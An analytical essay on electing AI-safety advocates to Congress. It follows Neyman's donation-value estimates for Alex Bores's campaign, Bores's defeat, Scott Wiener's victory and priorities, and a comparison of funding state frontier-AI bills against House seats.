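The result depends heavily on the assumption that Wiener would give AI safety 70 percent as much attention as Bores would have. At 80 percent, the two men would be equally valuable, and at equal attention Wiener would be worth a quarter more than Bores. Neyman acknowledged writing the analysis in less than a day. It is useful for showing how much the comparison depends on Wiener's priorities, but it is poor evidence of what those priorities are.

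Bores's later conduct fits the forecast. He put AI safety at the centre of his campaign while a super PAC was spending millions of dollars against him, and he stayed with the subject after he lost. But he never had to choose between AI and other issues in Congress, so the forecast remains untested. His campaign may still have influenced the person who beat him. Good Authority describes earlier work by Sulkin, who found that winners regularly take up the issues their challengers stressed. She studied members of Congress and their challengers, though, and a primary for an open seat may work differently.

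Two recent documents can be compared with the forecast for Wiener, and they point in different directions. *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform*, published by his campaign, calls for a federal AI safety regulator, minimum safety standards, outside checks on whether companies meet them, and steep fines. He would let courts halt development at a company that repeatedly and wilfully broke the rules. He would also make developers publish their complete model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, with trade secrets removed. These proposals go well beyond SB 53 and would restore some of what he lost with SB 1047.

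The platform is good evidence that he agrees with safety advocates, though not with those who want a pause in frontier development, since he doesn't propose one. It is little evidence of what he would prioritise. AI comes first because this is a technology platform, with no section on housing. Catastrophic risk is the third of ten headings on AI, which also include unemployment benefits, electricity prices and deepfakes.

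In his victory statement in November, Wiener listed what San Francisco had voted for. Homes came first, then health care, then clean energy and transport, then science, education and immigrants. AI appeared in the fifth of six items, as an example of what people, rather than "massive corporations", should decide. This looks like the order Neyman predicted, but Wiener was thanking voters in one of the country's most expensive housing markets, and that same month he urged Congress to act on AI within its first 100 days.

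Neither document is conclusive evidence of what he will prioritise, because neither required him to give anything up. He had not yet had to pick a committee, hire a legislative director or ask a colleague for a favour, all of which happen between December and the spring.

Judging by the NBC exit poll, Neyman's condition about public attention seems to have been met. That should raise the chance that Wiener works mainly on AI more than the chance that he works on catastrophic risk. Voters worried about AI may be thinking of their electricity bills or their jobs, and his platform has plenty to offer them. Within a year, he could keep his promise to lead on AI by writing a good law on data centres, without addressing catastrophic risk.

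One reader of Neyman's recommendations thought that Bores was too keen on AI innovation and on staying ahead of other countries, and might resist a ban on frontier development more firmly than an average Democrat would. For a group that wants such a ban, a member who ranks AI first and prefers moderate rules could be worse than one who has never thought about AI. Advocates should decide what counts as agreement before they judge whether a politician agrees with them.

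The other objection is that California loses Wiener, who could have stayed in the State Senate through 2028. Neyman later added a note that he had left this out. He thought it was roughly offset by a benefit he had also left out, that donations would bring Wiener and safety advocates closer together if Wiener lost and stayed in Sacramento. Wiener has now won, so that benefit no longer offsets the loss.

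AI will probably be one of Wiener's two main subjects in 2027, along with housing. Catastrophic risk from AI is less likely to be his first priority, because he has worked on housing for a decade and his AI agenda has many other items.

### A test on Jay Obernolte

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is a useful test of these signals because he already has a federal record. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and built a video game company. He served in the California State Assembly from 2014 to 2020 and has been in the House since January 2021.

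In 2020 a forecaster would have found little about AI safety in his state record, because the legislature was barely discussing it. His technical knowledge was the only clue that he might prioritise it. In Congress, he backed a 2023 bill to give academic researchers access to computing power and data for AI, and he led the bill when it was reintroduced in 2025. In 2024 he chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, with Ted Lieu as co-chair, and that December it published a report with 89 recommendations. By January 2025, his command of the subject, repeated attention to it and year of task force work made it reasonable to expect that he would write a major AI bill if he got the chance.

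The same evidence was a poor guide to what the bill would contain. In May 2025 Obernolte voted for the budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Few people would have predicted from that vote that fourteen months later he would introduce the FRONTIER Act, which goes further than any state's frontier law. The act's preemption clause was less surprising, and it shows that former state legislators don't always protect state powers. Obernolte spent six years in a state legislature before becoming a leading House advocate of limiting what states may do about AI.

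Wiener has a stronger reason to resist, because SB 53 is his own law. But he opposed preemption as a state senator whose work was at risk. In Congress he will get more credit for passing a federal law than for leaving California's alone, so a bill that copied SB 53 and barred states from passing anything stricter might tempt him more than it would have a year ago.

Moving into the minority in January will reduce Obernolte's ability to act but won't change his views or interests. Democrats will still want him as a co-author on bills, because they need Republican votes in the Senate.

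A single case is a weak test, and this one was chosen with hindsight. Obernolte is worth writing about because he took up AI. Few people study members who looked just as promising on paper but then did nothing about AI.

### What to watch in 2027

Most of the useful evidence about Wiener will arrive by the end of April. The later events in the table are rarer but more informative, because they would force him to disappoint someone.

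| When | What to look for | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| January | His first choice of committee | Energy and Commerce or Science: AI ranks higher than expected. Financial Services: housing comes first. If leaders refuse his request, lower only the estimate of what he can do. |
| By the end of February | Who handles AI in his office | A paid specialist, or the aide who worked on SB 53, is a good sign. A fellow on an outside salary changes little. |
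| By mid-April, the end of the first 100 days | The bills he leads, and what they cover | A frontier safety bill is a small plus, and a larger one if he has recruited a Republican or a member of the right committee. If his AI bills are all about jobs or electricity, lower the estimate for catastrophic risk. |
| Spring | His requests to the Appropriations Committee | A request for more money to test frontier models is a small plus. |
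| When a committee takes up a frontier AI bill | Whether members offer amendments he has drafted | If they do, raise the estimates of both his interest and his influence. |
| When leaders want his vote for a weak federal ceiling | Whether he refuses in public | A refusal is the best evidence available in his first year. A vote in favour should lower the estimate of his agreement, unless the federal rule is at least as strict as SB 53. |
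| Within two weeks of a serious AI incident | Whether he has a bill or amendment ready | A ready text shows earlier work. A statement alone changes nothing. |
| Any time | Whether Obernolte backs a bill that lets states set stricter rules | If he does, raise the chance of a bipartisan law that leaves SB 53 standing. |

A single disappointing answer shouldn't count for much, since a freshman controls few of these events. But if his committee request, his hires and his first bills all point to housing, advocates should stop counting on him as their lead sponsor. They could still rely on him to vote with them and to give good comments on other people's drafts. They could take their main bill to Lieu, Lori Trahan or Don Beyer while there is still time in the session.

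## What does it cost to elect a safety advocate to Congress, and is the seat worth it?

When Alex Bores announced his run for the House on 20 October 2025, Eric Neyman estimated that $85,000 given to the campaign that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. He also estimated that having Bores in Congress would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by about 1 in 5,000. Neyman showed how he reached these numbers, which people asking for political donations rarely do, so others can check them.

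### The price of one percentage point

In New York's 12th district, whoever wins the Democratic primary wins the seat, so Neyman modelled only the primary. Extra money changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost narrowly, so he first estimated the chance of a narrow loss.

For a rough estimate, Neyman assumed that the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so the chance of a margin under one point was 1 in 30. With three main candidates, he gave Bores a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two and, if he did, a one-half chance of coming second. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 90, or 1.1 percent, chance that Bores would lose by less than one point. A simulation based on Neyman's guesses about each candidate's vote share gave 1.45 percent. He expected about 90,000 votes, which makes 1,000 votes slightly more than one point, and he settled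 on a 1.6 percent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.

He then took $100 as the usual cost of gaining one more vote in a primary and tripled it, because advertising in New York is expensive and he expected the race to be well funded. At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000 and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 a point.

Neyman then adjusted that figure. He counted a dollar given on launch day as worth two and a half dollars given in 2026, because early money impresses the unions and politicians who are deciding whom to endorse. He also deducted 10 percent because a well-funded Bores campaign might provoke Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, into spending more against him.

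cost of one point = ($300 × 1,000 ÷ 1.6) ÷ 2.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $83,000

He rounded this to $85,000. For gifts made later in 2025, which he counted as worth only twice as much as 2026 money, the price was about $105,000.

Of these inputs, only the turnout came from records, and even that could easily have been wrong, since the same primary drew about 90,000 voters in 2020, 2022 and 2024 but only 45,000 in 2018. Neyman based the figure of $100 per vote on his feel for campaigns and on numbers experts mention casually, and he told readers not to trust it very much. If a vote costs $1,000, a point costs about $280,000. If early money also has no special value, a point costs almost $700,000. One reader rebuilt the model with ranges instead of single figures and gave a 50% chance that the true price was between $36,000 and $380,000. Most of that spread came from uncertainty about the cost of a vote.

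Donors could give up to $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election, and a candidate who loses the primary has to return the second half. Giving also carried a career risk, because political donations are public and the Trump administration may hold them against people who apply for federal jobs. Neyman thought a technical researcher should still give the maximum unless the chance of seeking a federal job, multiplied by the good the researcher would do there as a share of the good Bores would do in Congress, came to more than 2 percent. Someone with a 10 percent chance of applying who would do 3 percent as much good as Bores should therefore give, since the product is only 0.3 percent. For policy researchers he set the limit at 1 percent, and he thought many of them should not donate. He also thought that small gifts, such as $250, were generally not worth the risk for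 people in AI safety who had no recent record of giving to Democrats.

### From a seat to existential risk

Neyman multiplied four numbers to value the seat:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

The 5 percent is how much he thinks existential risk depends on whether the U.S. government makes generally wise or unwise decisions about AI. He attributes 10 percent of the government's influence to Congress and most of the rest to the executive branch. He thinks Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He then doubles the result because about half of Bores's expected impact would come from roles outside Congress, such as cabinet secretary.

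All four numbers are guesses, not based on data. Halving all of them gives 1 in 80,000, and doubling them gives about 1 in 310. Anyone who thinks government decisions barely affect the risk, or that the risk is tiny, should get a much lower figure than any of these.

Neyman gave Bores a 4 percent chance of joining the cabinet, 2 percent of becoming a governor and 0.2 percent of becoming president. If those offices account for half of his expected impact, as the final doubling implies, they would have to be worth, on average, about sixteen times as much as his House seat. That is believable for a commerce secretary who licenses chip exports, but less so for the governor of a state that already has a frontier AI law.

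The 2 percent estimate is the hardest to defend because nobody can observe how much better Congress is "on AI". Most of the research on junior members points to a lower number, since committee chairs have most of the influence. But a member who fixed the preemption clause in a federal bill that passed could exceed 2 percent with that one change.

At $85,000 a point, a whole seat would cost $8.5 million. Neyman used this figure to compare the campaign with other things donors could fund. He wasn't claiming that $8.5 million would win the race, because each additional dollar buys less than the one before. By his estimate, the same money could start about ten careers in AI policy, and he thought ten typical careers would probably do substantially less good than Bores in Congress. In a later note, he rated donations to Bores about 25 times as effective as donations to standard AI-safety charities.

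Another reader restated the result as $4 million to $5 million for each hundredth of a percentage point reduction in existential risk, below the $100 million threshold he had seen used for a good bet. Halving all four of Neyman's guesses about the seat raises that cost to $68 million, which is still under the threshold, though not at the price Neyman gave six months later.

### Five votes for $3,500

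Neyman had expected Bores to say little about AI during the campaign, because voters weren't thinking about it. In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores its main target, and he began talking about AI constantly. National newspapers wrote about the billionaires trying to stop him.

In April 2026 Neyman revised his figures in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, where he estimated that a $3,500 donation would win Bores about five votes and raise his chance of victory by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is $700 per vote and roughly $350,000 per percentage point, four times the launch-day price.

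Without the bonus for early money, Neyman's October figure was already about $208,000 a point. The race then looked closer than he had expected, which made money about 1.5 times as valuable. But outside groups were spending substantially more than expected, Bores had raised somewhat more, and Neyman had come to think campaign spending matters slightly less, which together cut the value of money by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying $208,000 by 2.5 and dividing by 1.5 gives $347,000.

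At that price, a whole seat would cost about $35 million. If Neyman's four guesses about its value were each halved too, each hundredth of a percentage point reduction in existential risk would cost $280 million, well above the reader's threshold. Neyman still considered a donation to Bores the best one available, partly because he had raised his estimate of what a win would be worth.

Volunteering could be more effective than donating. Neyman guessed that phone calls and door-knocking would gain one vote for every five to ten hours, but that volunteers who talked to voters they already knew might gain one every hour. By his figures, an hour of those conversations was worth as much as a $700 donation.

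### Bores's defeat

Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026. With 87 percent of the votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Lasher had been the favourite throughout. He was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring representative, and had been a policy director for Governor Hochul. Both of them endorsed him.

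Groups concerned with AI spent more than $27 million on the race, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least another $10 million. The table uses Transformer's figures.

| Who spent it | On which side | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
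| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people in the AI-safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

Other reports give different totals. On the morning of the primary, Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, put Leading the Future's spending at over $7 million and Public First Action's at $10 million. Leading the Future told her that its opponents had spent $21 million through five super PACs. Super PACs must report this spending to the Federal Election Commission, so their filings are a better source for the exact sums. In all the press totals, the groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future. But with Bloomberg's money included, the two sides were almost even, at about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him.

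The $19 million can't have won votes at anything like $700 each, because that would have been about 27,000 votes. If turnout was near 90,000, Bores received only about 31,500 in total, and most of those people would surely have voted for him without a super PAC. Much of the $19 million also arrived late in the race, when Neyman thought money was worth least.

### Which of Neyman's assumptions failed

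Bores's defeat is weak evidence against Neyman's estimate of how much an extra dollar would change the odds. Neyman gave Bores a 20 percent chance in October and 30 percent in April, so he already thought Bores would probably lose. A single race can't show the effect of an extra dollar. Testing that would take dozens of similar primaries in which some candidates happened to get more money than others.

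Bores did better than Neyman predicted in October, when Neyman guessed that Bores would get 25 percent of the vote to Lasher's 35. Transformer reports that Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the primary. But nobody can say how much of the improvement came from donations, since Bores was also getting unusual press coverage and campaigning on a subject that voters were starting to care about.

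Several of Neyman's assumptions were wrong. He thought there was an 80 percent chance that Leading the Future would oppose Bores however little Bores raised, and that strong fundraising might then provoke it to spend about $300,000 more. In the less likely case that Bores's fundraising brought it into the race, he expected it to spend around $2 million. It spent over $8 million. Neyman made the 10 percent deduction because he expected this spending to hurt Bores, but by April he thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances by getting him favourable coverage. The deduction was therefore based on too low an estimate of the spending, and possibly on a mistaken view of its effect.

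He also underestimated what it costs to win a vote. His second estimate was more than double his first. A campaign's first million dollars can introduce an unknown candidate, but in a race where outside groups have already spent tens of millions, most persuadable voters have seen the advertisements many times.

The most important omission was the harm done by losing in public. By April, Neyman thought Leading the Future was mainly trying to make an example of Bores to scare other politicians out of supporting AI regulation. The crypto industry's super PAC had done much the same in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. People working on AI policy in Washington told Neyman that the tactic was already working, and that advisers were warning members of Congress not to take pro-safety positions.

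This makes an extra vote more valuable to a donor, because a win would have weakened the threat. But it is also a reason to be cautious about putting up a candidate in the first place, since a candidate with a 30 percent chance of winning has a 70 percent chance of giving the other side a victory to publicize.

Leading the Future made surprisingly little of its victory, issuing a bland statement about a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Transformer concluded from the race that AI wasn't yet a winning issue, but that opposing the industry might not be catastrophic for a politician.

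### Wiener's victory

Neither Scott Wiener's win nor Bores's loss shows whether donating was worthwhile. When Wiener announced his run in October 2025, Nancy Pelosi hadn't yet said whether she would retire. Neyman put the chance that she would at 60 percent, and Wiener's chance of winning at 45 percent if she did and 10 percent if she didn't, or about 30 percent overall. He considered a launch-day donation to Wiener about 75 percent as good as one to Bores. Pelosi announced her retirement two weeks later.

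Wiener led San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan by about 11 points in partial counts of both the primary and the general election. The California Secretary of State's partial count of the June primary had him ahead by 41.1 percent to 29.8, or about 25,000 votes. In November, with 57 percent of the vote counted, he led by 55 percent to 44, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Chan expected the margin to narrow but saw no path to victory and conceded.

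A few thousand dollars given in the last months therefore almost certainly didn't change who won. Early donations might have helped by attracting endorsements or discouraging rivals. But Wiener had raised $1 million before he announced, had strong support from housing and LGBTQ groups, and had represented the city for years, so he could probably have won without donors who cared about AI.

Those donations may still have achieved something. Neyman thinks representatives who raise more tend to get better committee seats, and Wiener's influence on AI depends heavily on his committees. But this is an argument for giving to a candidate who is already likely to win, which differs from Neyman's argument for Bores.

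### What the losing candidates would have done

Advocates have to compare what Bores would have done in Congress with what Lasher is likely to do. Both men served in the State Assembly, which passed the RAISE Act by a wide margin. In his victory speech, Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race. He promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, oppose the government's use of AI for mass surveillance, and work for national wage insurance.

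Lasher will probably vote for most AI regulation that Democrats bring to the floor, so Bores's vote would have added very little. Transformer's list of Lasher's commitments doesn't include catastrophic risk, and he didn't make AI nearly as central to his campaign as Bores did. He therefore seems unlikely to spend his first year on audit rules or the definition of a safety incident. Nearly all of what advocates lost was the legislation Bores would have drafted and the attention he would have given the issue.

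Neyman didn't explicitly subtract what the alternative member would do when estimating 2 percent. If Lasher does a quarter of the good that Bores would have done, the seat's value falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 6,700. If he does half, it falls to 1 in 10,000. A quarter seems closer to the truth, although Lasher could learn the subject quickly if he wanted to.

The value of electing Wiener in San Francisco also depends on how he differs from Chan, who would probably have voted much as he will but had no comparable record of writing AI-safety law.

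Because Wiener won, Bores might also have added less than Neyman expected. The first expert in Congress fixes the most obvious mistakes, so a second adds less, but is still useful, particularly on a different committee.

### What Sacramento and Albany lose

New York elects its whole Assembly every two years, and nobody can run for the Assembly and the House in the same election. Bores had to give up his Assembly seat to run for the House, so he will leave the legislature even though he lost the House race. Andrew Gounardes, whom Janssen describes as the RAISE Act's other champion, is the obvious person to lead on AI safety there now. He sits in the State Senate, so he will need a new partner in the Assembly, ideally one with enough goodwill to get a contested bill to a vote.

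New York can manage without that partner for a while, because the most urgent work there in 2027 is on the rules the new enforcement office will write. Bores can submit comments on those rules as a private citizen, and his nonprofit has the money to hire experts.

Wiener leaves the California Senate halfway through his term, and a special election will fill his seat. The winner will not inherit his standing with colleagues. State Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan could plausibly take over his AI work, since each passed a law on AI auditing in 2026. Wiener's particular advantage was that he had fought Governor Newsom over one frontier bill and reached a deal with him on the next. But Newsom leaves office in January, so Wiener would have lost much of that advantage even if he had stayed.

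Bores was leaving Albany whether he won or not, so his donors weren't responsible for that loss and could only affect whether he reached Congress. Wiener would have stayed in the State Senate until 2028 if he had lost, so the people who helped him win took a legislator away from California. Anyone who persuades a state champion to run should count the state's full loss in both cases.

### The same calculation for a state bill

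A state bill has to get through several stages before it reduces any risk, so we can again estimate its value by multiplying a series of factors. The numbers below are illustrative, except for the record of governors' signatures.

| Step | Illustrative value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature passes the bill | 50% | California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier bills; Utah's bill died in its Senate |
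| The governor signs it | 75% | Governors have signed three of the four frontier bills that reached them |
| Share of its strength that remains | 40% | New York's bill lost its release ban and 90 percent of its maximum fines; Illinois kept its audit |
| Share of frontier developers covered | 80% | The main American companies do business in the large states; some foreign ones may not |
| Survival of federal preemption | s | Left open |

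Multiplying the four known values gives 0.12, so the bill is worth 0.12 × s times as much as a full-strength law covering every developer. The law counts as surviving if it stays in force or if Congress replaces it with something at least as strict, since its purpose has still been met.

These steps depend on each other. A sponsor can often make a signature more likely by weakening the bill, as Bores did in New York, or keep the bill strong and risk a veto, as Wiener did with SB 1047. So an advocate who raises one number in the table should usually lower another.

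To compare the two routes, suppose a campaign for a strong state bill costs $2 million, which is also an illustrative figure. California and New York require lobbying groups to report their spending, so advocates can replace it with what real coalitions spent on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A campaign aimed at legislators should at least cost less than one aimed at voters. Street Sheet's *Election Recap* (2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor and his allies spent almost $12 million on three local ballot measures in November.

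At Neyman's April price, the same $2 million would raise a House candidate's chance of winning by 5.7 points. If a full-strength law were worth exactly as much as the seat, the two routes would be equal when

0.12 × s = 0.057, so s = 48%

Neyman's guess about how much government decisions affect existential risk doesn't change the comparison, because both sides depend on it equally. The result depends instead on how much a strong law is worth compared with a seat. The table gives the survival probability above which the state bill is a better use of money than the seat.

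| Price of one point in a House race | Law worth half a seat | Law worth one seat | Law worth two seats | Law worth five seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $85,000 (launch day) | Never equal | Never equal | 98% | 39% |
| $350,000 (April 2026) | 95% | 48% | 24% | 10% |

"Never equal" means the House race is the better use of the money even if the state law is certain to survive. But the top row overstates the case for the House race, because it assumes $2 million raises the candidate's chance of winning by more than 23 percentage points. Neyman's price was for a much smaller gift, and later dollars would have raised the chance by less.

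Timing matters as much as anything else in choosing between a candidate and a state bill. A donor who finds a promising candidate before the campaign launches should often fund the candidate. Two months before the primary, after both sides have spent millions, a donor should probably fund the state bill unless the bill is unlikely to survive.

The break-even survival probability also depends on the cost of the state campaign. If the campaign cost only $500,000, the break-even probability for a law worth one seat would fall to 12 percent at the April price and 49 percent at the launch-day price. If it cost $5 million, even a law certain to survive would be worth less per dollar than the seat at the April price. The seat is also worth less if the rival candidate would do some of the same work. If Lasher would do half of what Bores would have done, every percentage in the table falls by half.

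The relative value of a strong law and a seat is harder to estimate than their costs. A representative in a safe seat may serve for twenty years and work on many bills, and Neyman's value for the seat also includes the chance of higher office. But a state law binds developers directly from the day it takes effect, and other legislatures can copy it. An advocate who wants companies to face a real limit on dangerous releases might reasonably value one good law at several seats. Someone who thinks only the federal government can deal with the worst risks might value it at less than half a seat.

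A survival probability of 48 percent is lower than it sounds, because it covers the whole period in which the law is supposed to work. Over five years, it means about a 14 percent chance of cancellation each year. Trump and congressional Republicans spent nineteen months trying to override state AI laws without cancelling a frontier AI law, which suggests the yearly risk has so far been lower. But most of these laws are too new to have been worth a serious lawsuit, and one federal statute could cancel all of them at once.

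The same chain gives a rough estimate of the loss to California if Wiener leaves Sacramento. Suppose that his absence lowers the chance of passing one strong bill before 2028 from 50 percent to 40 percent, and that the law would have a 50 percent chance of surviving. California's expected loss is then 1.2 percent of the value of a full-strength law. If such a law is worth as much as one seat in Congress, the loss from his move to Washington is very small. If it is worth five seats and nobody else can pass the bill, the loss rises to 30 percent of the value of his seat in Congress.
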